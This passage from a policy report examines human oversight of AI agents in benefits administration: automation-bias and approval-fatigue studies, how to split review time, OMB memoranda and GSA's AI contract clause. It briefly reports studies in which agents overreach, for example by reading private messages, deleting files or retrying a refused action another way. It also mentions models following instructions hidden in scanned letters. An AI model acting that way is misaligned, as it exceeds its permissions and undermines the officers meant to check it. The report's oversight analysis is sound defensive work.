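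Stereotypes can affect which advice people accept. In two experiments from 2021, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Tracking override rates, as Singapore advises, would reveal this problem only if the agency compared the rates across groups of claimants, which Green also recommends.

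### How often people approve what an agent should not do

Studies of people supervising agents are newer and mostly concern personal or office software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

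One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, an AI model had already let eight harmless actions through, and participants decided on the remaining ten, which included all seven that went too far. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

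| How participants supervised the agent | Overreaching actions they approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided every action | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Decided what the model passed to them | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules first | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a high degree of control, so an agency should not treat officers' confidence as evidence that its approval process works.

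Fatigue is probably not the main explanation, because the session was short. People who decided all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. Some of the extra actions may have looked helpful. In that group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

This is a single-author preprint about an invented day with nothing at stake. Some members of the group that set rules joined after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically reliable difference left was between that group and the group that decided every action. Officers deciding about somebody else's income may be more careful than these participants, or less careful because the loss would not be theirs.

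The design of the approval screen seems to make a large difference to how many unsafe requests reviewers approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several designs. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a display organised around consequences. The difference between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance, but both did much better than the conventional prompt. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the consequence display.

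This could help when the renewal agent asks to record "no reply". On a conventional screen, an officer would see a routine file update. A better screen would show the address the agent wrote to, any other address in the file, and a warning that the entry may suspend the claimant's payment.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests may approve them with less and less attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and computer files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and some reports had both problems. Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing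 went wrong, so these numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is.

A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that an agent deserves more autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that such a run may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. So when a benefits officer refuses an action, the software should also block other ways of achieving the same result.

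*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways software makers can reduce the number of approval prompts. An agent can work freely inside a closed environment and ask only when it needs to reach outside. A person can approve a whole plan at the start instead of each step. Some tools also let the reviewer edit an action before approving it.

Editing would suit the renewal agent well, because an officer could correct an address and send the letter without starting again. Approving whole plans would be riskier, because an officer who had not seen that the address was wrong could sensibly agree to a plan to write to the claimant, wait 28 days and then propose an outcome.

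### Why some reviewers do better than others

Besides seeing the score, Allegheny's workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct facts when the software read them as zeros. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the facts the model had used, so they could disagree with its weighting but could not discover that it had missed something. An officer who reads only the agent's summary of a medical file is in a similar position.

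The Allegheny workers also had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool arrives will do as well. They cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice. An agency that introduces an AI agent to save time could leave officers with fewer minutes per case and new recruits with no chance to learn to assess a file unaided.

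Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the public and found the cadets less prone to automation bias. It attributes some of this difference to training in decision-making and in AI. But West Point selects its cadets carefully, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, however, report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it repeatedly.

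Fear of blame can make reviewers more or less willing to override the agent. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who must answer to others for their decisions show less automation bias. However, an officer who wrongly overrides the agent has made a visible personal error, while one who approves a bad proposal can blame the system. If overrides also need a written reason or a supervisor's signature, approval becomes the easier choice. The benefits agency could reduce this imbalance by requiring a short reason for approving a termination as well as for refusing one.

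Green describes how blame can fall on staff even when their leaders chose a poor system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better investigators might have prevented this arrest, but their leaders had decided to use such an unreliable system.

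Rare errors are harder to catch because people rely more on a system they have seen perform well. If the agent is right in 97% of cases, an officer who approves everything will also be right in 97%, and she will seldom see evidence that checking was necessary. Experiments usually include far more errors. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day went too far, and half the requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* were unsafe. Officers in a real office may therefore miss a larger share of errors than these participants did.

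### What 33 hours of checking can achieve

How many errors officers catch also depends on how an agency divides their time. Suppose a larger version of the renewal agent proposes 1,000 outcomes a day, of which 30 are wrong. Spending two minutes on each case would take about 33 hours, a day's work for four or five officers. In the same time, they could spend twenty minutes on each of 100 cases.

| How officers spend the 33 hours | Errors among the cases they check | Share of those errors they detect | Errors caught |
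| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two minutes on all 1,000 cases | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Twenty minutes on a random 100 | 3 | 90% | About 3 |
| Twenty minutes on a flagged 100 | 18 | 90% | About 16 |

The detection rates are assumptions, not results from the experiments. The last row also assumes that flagging unusual cases, such as files with two addresses, puts 60% of the errors into the 100 cases that officers check.

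For flagging to catch more errors than a quick check of every case, the flagged cases must contain at least 56% of the errors. If they contain 20%, officers catch about five errors, and if the flags are no better than chance, they catch about three. The comparison also depends on the share of errors officers detect in a two-minute check. If they detect 20% instead of 50%, checking every case catches only six errors, and flagging would do slightly better if the flagged cases contained a quarter of the errors.

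The random sample catches the fewest errors, but it is the only one of the three approaches that gives a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong. One day's sample gives only a rough estimate, because finding three errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 8%. After 20 working days, with 2,000 cases checked, the range would narrow to roughly 2.2% to 3.8%, if the 90% detection rate is right.

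Officers could often sensibly review a mixture of cases, such as 80 flagged cases a day and 20 chosen at random from the rest. If the 80 contained half of the errors, officers would catch about 14 a day. In 20 days they would also check 400 unflagged cases and could expect to find about six errors there. If they found many more, they would know the flags were missing too many errors.

The table leaves out correct proposals that officers overturn. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology overview, notes that human review can introduce errors into accurate outputs. If officers who spend two minutes per case reversed 2% of the 970 correct proposals, they would create about 19 errors while catching 15, so the agency would make fewer errors without the check. At the same rate, officers reviewing 100 flagged cases would create fewer than two errors.

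The law may limit an agency's choice. Canada requires an officer to make every final decision at Level III, and Oklahoma bars agents from approving benefits independently. An agency also should not let a wrongful termination escape review because its flags missed the file. If 100 of the 1,000 daily proposals would reduce or end an award, officers could spend the whole 33 hours reviewing those, at twenty minutes each. They would catch 90% of the errors most likely to leave a claimant without money. They would catch no errors among the renewals, so the agency would need extra hours to sample those.

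An agency can measure its officers' detection rate by adding test files with known errors to their daily work. The files must look real, and decisions on them must not affect payments. If officers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate probably lies between about 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that an approval rule based on a 90% detection rate is unsafe.

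### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green would make tests of this kind a condition of using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Under his proposal, an agency must first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Developers would run quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, then test the people who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring after launch. It would have to publish its explanation and evidence, and could not start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved them. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

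Green would put the burden of proof on agencies, with governments assuming that human oversight does not work until an agency shows otherwise. He would also ban some uses outright, and he would leave decisions entirely to people where they need much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine similarly argue for mandatory tests, although they accept that oversight sometimes succeeds. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic and sets out practical measures to improve it.

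Tests before launch have limits. Officers may concentrate harder when they know they are being studied, and test cases usually contain more errors than ordinary work. A good result may also no longer hold after the supplier changes the model or the caseload doubles. These limits are reasons to keep testing with planted files after launch, but they do not justify launching without evidence.

More fundamentally, human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. It makes an identifiable person answerable for the decision. It also gives the claimant someone she can appeal to, and someone who can listen and take account of circumstances the designers did not foresee. She may reasonably want this even if the officer makes no fewer mistakes than the agent. In-Mind reports that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, so governments that judged officers only by their effect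 on accuracy might remove them altogether.

Green does not want to remove people either, but he thinks the appearance of oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable. He also points out that a right to human review after a decision helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it, and that the harm may happen before the review.

The reply about legitimacy is persuasive when an officer hears a claimant's appeal and has the time and authority to change the result. It is much weaker when an officer spends two minutes on each of 1,000 proposals, because she never meets the claimants and has no time to consider anything unusual. For officers who approve proposals, the agency should measure how many planted errors they catch. For appeals, it should measure how many claimants reach an officer before their payments stop, and how often the officer changes the decision.

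## United States: federal rules for high-impact AI and the GSA contract clause

US federal agencies work under two memoranda that OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems. The memoranda bind agencies but not their suppliers, so each agency has to turn its duties into contract terms. Since 19 October 2026, GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has had a standard clause, 552.239-7001, that covers some of those terms.

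The clause mainly protects government data in large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots and most agents. A few of its terms also affect whether officials can see what an agent did, stop it, and find out if its supplier has changed it.

### When an output is the principal basis for a decision

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, employment and government services. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, and an agency that considers one of its systems an exception must document why.

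If a US agency used the renewal agent, the agent's proposals to end awards would almost certainly count as high-impact. They would still count if an officer signed the decision but relied mainly on the proposal. An agent that only summarised medical files would be a harder case, because the agency could argue that the officer based her decision on her own reading. Oklahoma's standard would cover that summary if it "materially influences" the decision, and Canada's Directive covers any system that supports a decision.

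The US test therefore depends on how officers work. If an officer opens the medical evidence in every case, the summary may only save her time. But if she has two minutes per file, the summary is in practice the basis for her decision, whatever the procedure manual requires. The agency could check this by logging which documents officers open.

M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI suits agents because it covers actions as well as decisions. The letter asking a claimant for a missing document is an action, and its effect could be significant because she may lose the award if she doesn't reply. But an agency could class the letter as routine correspondence, and the definition gives no method for adding up the effects of a series of small steps.

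### Minimum practices, waivers and pilots

OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI, and told them to stop using systems that did not comply. An agency must test the system before launch in conditions close to real use, complete an impact assessment, and monitor the system after launch. It must train the staff who operate the system and arrange suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public.

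The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its likely effects on people, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. Canada's questionnaire instead produces a score that can require an officer to make the decision, and a single mitigation point can remove that requirement. The US assessment has no score, so it neither triggers nor removes such a requirement automatically. The agency decides whether suitable oversight means approving each termination or looking at weekly statistics.

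The practices do not include a general duty to tell a claimant that AI contributed to a decision against her. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required agencies to notify people when certain uses of AI led to adverse decisions. A claimant can still appeal, and other laws may entitle her to reasons for the decision. But if she does not know that an AI agent wrote to her old address and recorded that she did not reply, she may use her appeal to argue about her medical condition instead of the misaddressed letter.

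An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after a written assessment. The officer must find that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The first ground is easy to justify in some cases, such as when an agency might need to keep a safety system running while it completes the paperwork. The second is much broader, since a benefits agency with a large backlog could describe almost any delay as an impediment to critical operations. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The main checks are that the agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them.

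Pilot programs are also exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, time-limited and certified by the chief AI officer. Agencies should still apply the practices where possible and let people opt in or out. Canada's Directive has no such exemption for pilots whose outputs affect real clients, and a pilot's size is a poor guide to how much it could harm each person in it.

In Government Executive's survey, taken the month before the deadline, fewer than a third of the executives reported documented stop procedures. This is indirect evidence about readiness, since an agency without such procedures would struggle to show that it had a working fail-safe. The survey covered agencies' AI in general, however, so it does not show how many high-impact systems met the deadline or continued under a waiver.

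### Buying rules and lessons that agencies do not share

M-25-22 applies to most AI purchases that agencies began after September 2025. An agency must tell bidders if it expects to use the system for a high-impact purpose, and the contract must let the agency carry out the minimum practices. The timing is right because suppliers are still competing for the contract. Contracts must also prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and protect the agency's ability to switch suppliers.

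These duties leave each agency to work out its own contract wording. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that agencies do not systematically collect or share lessons from their AI purchases. Suppose one agency learns that a supplier's stop control takes six hours to work because the supplier has to open a support ticket first. If nobody records and shares this, the next agency may buy the same product on the same terms. The supplier negotiates with many agencies and knows what terms each of them accepted.

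A standard clause can correct some of this imbalance, since every contracting officer starts from the same text. It cannot replace the lessons, particularly where the meaning of a phrase depends on what suppliers normally provide.

### How the clause changed between March and September

GSA circulated an early version of the clause in January 2026 and an informal draft in March, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In June, GSA published a revised draft for formal comment. The draft drew more than 75 responses, and GSA issued the final text on 28 September. Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' briefings, compares the June draft with the final clause. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) analyses the March version.

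| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts covered | Those for "AI capabilities" | Those in which an LLM will process government data | Those in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign technology | No components made or controlled by non-US entities | Ban removed | Contractor must maximise its use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
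| Companies behind the main contractor | Contractor answers for anyone who provides the AI | Four defined supply-chain roles, each with its own clause | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Detailed duties of neutrality | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | For non-compliance | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
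| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor's liability capped | Cap set at 25% of the affected order |

Most of the changes address objections from suppliers. The June draft applied the clause if an LLM "processed" government data. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, called this trigger ambiguous and said the clause departed too far from commercial practice. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers, arguing that companies offering services built on other firms' models would probably be unable to comply. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

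GSA did not go as far as BSA or Palantir wanted. Limiting the clause to developers would have exempted integrators. That would have been a serious mistake, because an integrator is often the agency's only direct supplier and can introduce its own errors.

An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and earlier drafts of the GSA clause turned this into contractual duties. Civil-society groups objected mainly to this political language, which the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and two other groups raised as a key concern. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman greeted the removal of the duties with that word and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

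Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods connected with the principles on request, and the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing for bias but told Will that she does not know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the accuracy duty to put political pressure on a supplier, though there is less opportunity to do so than before. Both points seem right. The results of an undefined test are also poor evidence in a contract dispute, because neither side can say in advance what counts as failing.

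GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the memorandum that contains GSA's revised rules, the agency's senior procurement executive encourages readers to compare the texts with AI tools (Koses, 2026).

### Which purchases of agents the clause covers

The final clause expressly covers agentic systems, as well as chatbots, generative assistants and document tools with LLM features, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. It would clearly apply to an agency that bought the renewal agent through GSA, but an agency that ran its own procurement would have to add similar terms itself.

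Two exceptions remove the clause from a contract automatically unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. One is for products in which the LLM is incidental. The other is for a contractor's internal systems that the government neither buys nor uses, even if they incidentally process government data.

The exception for internal systems makes sense for a contractor that uses a chatbot to draft its invoices, but it is harder to defend for one that does casework. Suppose the benefits agency hires a company to prepare renewal files, and the company's staff use an agent to read the medical evidence in them. Because the agency's own officers never use the agent, the company could argue that it is an internal "performance-support" system and that the clause does not apply. The agency could reply that reading medical evidence is the main service and not incidental to it. A contracting officer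 can avoid this dispute by stating in the contract that the clause applies.

M-25-21 would still bind the agency in that example, since it covers AI used on an agency's behalf. The agency would then have to test and monitor the agent, but its contract would lack the standard terms that would help it do so.

### "Commercially reasonable" means of intervention

For the use named in the contract, the GSA clause quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, requires the LLM to come with "commercially reasonable means" for officials to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did. The clause does not define "commercially reasonable". In a dispute, the two sides would probably argue about what suppliers of similar products offer and what it would cost to offer more.

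Agents are too new to have many settled customs of this kind. One supplier might provide a button that halts the agent immediately, while another accepts requests to halt it by email during office hours, and each could describe its own arrangement as normal. An agency that wanted to prove what the market offers would need evidence from other agencies' contracts, and the lack of shared lessons that GAO found makes that evidence harder to get.

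Flexible wording is defensible because the clause covers products from document editors to agents that can change official records. A tool that suggests better sentences needs no emergency stop, and a single standard strict enough for the renewal agent would add pointless cost to the editor. But this argument only works if somebody sets the stricter standard for the agent. The agency may be able to do so through the words "for the contracted use case", since it writes the description of that use. It could specify that a benefits officer can stop all outgoing letters and payment instructions within five minutes, at any hour, without contacting the supplier.

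Placing this duty on "the LLM" is also odd, because a model cannot provide a stop control by itself. The software around it sends the letters and changes the records. According to the Wiley briefing, the contractor must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the LLM is configured and deployed. An integrator would therefore have trouble arguing that a missing stop control was the model maker's responsibility.

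Under the clause, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government also "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance issues, which could have led to disputes over whether an issue existed. The final version is much better for an agency that sees forty stopped payments and does not yet know why.

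This right only prevents the supplier from treating a suspension as a breach. The officer looking at the forty cases also needs a working control and the authority to use it, so the agency should delegate the right in advance to named staff on each shift.

### What a summary of steps can reveal

When a system uses reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps to produce an output, the contractor must make available a summary of the steps the system records. If the product has a screen, staff must be able to see the summary there. Agency software must also be able to collect the summary, along with an administrative audit trail, through a documented connection. MeriTalk notes that the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

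Excluding reasoning is less damaging than it seems because, as Rystrøm and colleagues warned, a language model's account of its own decision may not match the real basis for it. A fluent explanation of why the claimant no longer qualified could even distract the officer from the fact that the claimant never received the letter. A reliable list of what the agent opened, sent and changed would be more useful for finding that error.

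The amount of detail is a bigger problem. A supplier could accurately summarise the claimant's case as "requested document, received no reply in 28 days, proposed ending award". A fuller summary would give the address on the letter, the date the agent sent it, and the documents the agent opened, including the hospital letter with a newer address. Both summarise recorded steps, but an officer could find the mistake only from the fuller one.

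The duty also depends on what the system records. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that contractors must set up audit logging as part of protecting government data. A security log might show which account opened a file and when, which helps detect a breach. To reconstruct a benefit decision, the agency would also need the text the agent read, the instructions it was following, the model version, and any action that a person refused. Oklahoma requires that an outsider be able to reconstruct and replay consequential actions in benefits cases, and a federal agency could copy that requirement into its order.

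### Who owns the logs

The clause gives the government ownership of its data, meaning inputs to the LLM and outputs from it, so whether logs count as outputs affects what the agency can demand. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted logs and metadata as outputs. Speakers at a July listening session asked GSA to leave logs out, according to Alston & Bird, and the final clause excludes them.

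Suppliers have a reasonable case for keeping ownership of logs. A log can contain technical information about how a product works for all its customers, and a supplier that gave one customer ownership of the log might be unable to use it to fix faults. For ordinary software, the government rarely needs to own such records.

An agent's log may be the only evidence of how a claimant lost her income. The agency keeps a right to see the summary and the audit trail, but that right is weaker than ownership once the contract ends. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor must help the government export its data in open or standard formats and then permanently delete its own copies, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. If the logs are not government data, the agency may be unable to use the export duty to obtain them, and the contractor could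 discard them at the end of the contract while claimants still had time to appeal.

The contractor's duty to delete government data creates a second risk. That data clearly includes some of the agent's working material, such as the letter it drafted. If the agency forgets to copy this material before the contractor deletes it, the evidence is lost even though the contractor complied with the contract. The agency should therefore require regular copies of the complete log in its own storage from the first day, and keep them for as long as a claimant can challenge a decision.

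The final clause's definition of "government usage context" may also protect some logs from misuse. It is similar to the test Tillipman proposed: whether information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could learn this only by combining several records. A single record of when the renewal agent ran reveals little, but a year of such records could show how many awards the agency reviews, which cases it sends to officers, and when it is short of staff. The definition protects the government's confidentiality but does not give the agency a complete file on one claimant.

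### Notices of changes and incidents

The clause has several deadlines for different events, which Legal 500 and FedScoop set out.

| What happens | When the contractor must tell the government |
| --- | --- |
| A material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days in advance, in writing |
| A model provider announces that it will retire a model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
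| A material change that materially worsens bias, safety limits, performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days |
| A material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actually knowing about it |
| An incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until resolved |

Thirty days' notice of a new model is a substantial gain for agencies. The benefits agency could run the old and new models on several hundred past renewals and look for cases where the results differ. To do this, it needs access to both models during the notice period. The March draft required the contractor to provide both at the same time. Under the final clause, when another company retires the model, the contractor must use best efforts to provide access to its successor. That helps the agency continue working but may leave little or no overlap for testing, so the agency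 should ask for a fixed overlap period in its order.

The seven-day rule covers changes that make the system worse in specified ways. If the seven days run from the change, the agent could operate with weaker limits for a week before the agency heard about it. The larger version of the renewal agent in the previous section proposed about 100 reductions or terminations a day, so if it ran every day it could propose up to about 700 before the notice arrived. The supplier also has to decide that both the change and its effect are material, and it may judge this from average performance across all its customers. An update that improves most answers but causes the agent to misread handwritten medical letters could look like an improvement to the supplier.

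Contractors cannot give notice of changes or incidents they do not know about, and Legal 500 points out that they may depend on the model provider for this information. The 72-hour notice period for a violation starts only when the contractor has actual knowledge of it, so a contractor that monitors its supplier poorly may learn late and still meet the deadline. Agencies can reduce this problem by running a fixed set of test cases every week, without waiting for a notice.

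The June draft would have required a report of any security incident affecting a company that handled government data. The final clause covers only incidents that affect an LLM used for the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Contractors can also reuse reports made under FedRAMP, the shared federal security programme, if those contain the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time. Contractors must preserve evidence for 90 days. Removing duplicate reports is sensible because a contracting officer who receives hundreds of irrelevant notices may miss an important one.

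The definition of an incident suits data breaches better than mistakes by agents. Suppose the renewal agent begins ending awards after 18 days instead of 28 because it misreads a new instruction. Nobody has stolen or lost any data, and the case files are still available. The agency might argue that wrong entries affect the integrity of its records, but a supplier could reply that the system accurately recorded what the agent did. An order for an agent should therefore define a separate reportable event. It could cover any action the agent isn't permitted to take, any failure of an approval step or stop control, and any error that affects more than a set number of people.

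### Passing terms to subcontractors

Some of the most practical disputes over the drafts were about flow-down. The March version held the contractor responsible for any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI, whether or not the contractor had a contract with that entity (quoted in National Law Review, *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start*, 2026). The June draft replaced this with four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties.

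Role-based duties worked badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An integrator can run such a model on its own servers without dealing with the developer. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but said it was unworkable for contractors to pass the duties down to these developers (PSC, 2026). Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

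GSA largely accepted that principle. A contractor must now pass the relevant terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that they handle government data. If the renewal agent sends claimants' files to a model hosted by its developer, the terms apply to the developer. If the integrator runs a downloaded model itself, the developer doesn't receive the files, so the terms don't apply to it.

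This division makes sense for change notices. A downloaded model stays the same until the integrator replaces it, and the contract requires the integrator to give notice. A hosted model can change without any action by the integrator, so the agency also needs the maker's promise to give notice.

Rules that follow the data do not cover every risk, because a developer that never sees a file may still have built a flaw or a hidden behaviour into the model. GSA keeps some protection against this by waiving the flow-down of its foreign ownership and control requirements only for fully open models, whose code and training data are published along with the model itself. If only the weights are published, the contractor must still address who controls the model. The distinction is reasonable, although publication only makes inspection possible. Few benefits agencies could examine a large model's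 training data, and the main contractor would need to show that somebody competent had done so.

The main contractor must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and can offer their attestations and existing security certificates as evidence. An agency buying an AI agent should ask for more, because a cloud security certificate shows that a company protects stored files, but not whether its model often follows instructions hidden in a scanned letter.

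### Testing the model and testing the agent

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". It may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, ideological content and any other factor it chooses. Because the list is open-ended, the benefits agency has a strong basis for running planted files through the system, as the previous section recommended for officers.

But an automated assessment of a model may miss faults in the agent as a whole. The model could answer questions about eligibility rules very well while the connected letter system used an outdated address. To find that fault, testers would need a copy of the whole system, including the case files, letter templates and payment system, in which the agent could act without affecting anyone. M-25-21 requires testing before a high-impact system goes live, but the clause's right to assess the LLM does not by itself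 oblige the supplier to build this test environment, so the agency should buy it with the agent.

The new accuracy duty has a similar limit, because it applies only to prompts that seek factual information or analysis. For those prompts, contractors must use reasonable efforts to make the LLM acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An officer who asked the renewal agent for the claimant's address should therefore learn that the file contains two. But nobody asks that question during an ordinary renewal, so the agent sends the letter. Oklahoma's standard also covers actions, since it requires an agent to stop and call for a person when it meets an undefined condition. A federal agency can add the same rule to its list of permitted actions, which the agency has to write for itself.

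### The cap on decommissioning costs

The March draft made the contractor pay any reasonable costs of removing the system if the government ended the contract because the contractor failed to perform. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version capped this liability and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The final clause limits the contractor's liability to 25% of the affected task or delivery order (an individual purchase under a larger contract).

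Suppose the benefits agency placed a $2 million order for the renewal agent. If removing it and moving the work elsewhere cost $800,000, the contractor would pay at most $500,000 and the agency would pay the other $300,000. A known maximum lets suppliers include the risk in their prices, and without one a small company might not bid.

The cap works badly when an agency pays very little for important work. Under the new clause, a $1 order like the one Anthropic offered in 2025 would limit the contractor's liability for decommissioning to 25 cents. An agency that builds a benefits process around a nearly free agent should budget for the full cost of decommissioning it.

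The cost of decommissioning an agent is also separate from the cost of repairing the harm it did. The agency might have to find everyone whose payments the agent wrongly stopped, correct their records and pay arrears. A supplier could deny that this work is part of removing its product, so the agency should state in the order who pays for it.

### The clause's legal status and the November refresh

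GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it change its purchasing rules for a group of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new GSA solicitations from 19 October. They can also add it to existing contracts, but GSA's rules require them to give the contractor appropriate consideration, meaning something of value in return. The deviation remains in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations.

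This route put protections in place quickly, but it makes them easier to remove. A supplier that spends months renegotiating its agreement with a model maker cannot be sure the same terms will remain after rulemaking. The Professional Services Council had asked for a phased timetable. GSA allowed three weeks between issuing the final text and making it mandatory, although companies had seen drafts since the start of the year.

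Many agencies buy through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of contracts with terms agreed in advance. GSA periodically updates the terms through a "refresh" and sends existing contractors a modification to accept. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that GSA had planned to include the March draft in Refresh 31. By April, the National Law Review expected it in Refresh 32. In October, GSA intended to include the final clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. An agency placing an order should check whether the supplier's contract contains the clause, because the supplier may not yet have accepted the modification.

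Contractors usually have 60 days to accept, and GSA can decline to extend their contracts if they don't. This gives GSA more leverage over a large model maker or integrator than one benefits agency would have. It also explains why suppliers are concerned that the clause grants a licence for any lawful government purpose and takes precedence over their own terms. A similar conflict was behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

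Formal rulemaking had not begun when the clause took effect. GSA had promised a further public comment period but had not announced dates. The rulemaking could define "commercially reasonable" for agents that can change official records, including a maximum time to stop them and the minimum their logs must contain. GSA would need evidence of what suppliers can already provide, and agencies could start collecting it from their first orders under the clause.

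## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the limits on use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disagreed over a contract term similar to the one that worries GSA's suppliers. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law might allow them. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the two sides are still in court.

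### From a negotiation to a ban

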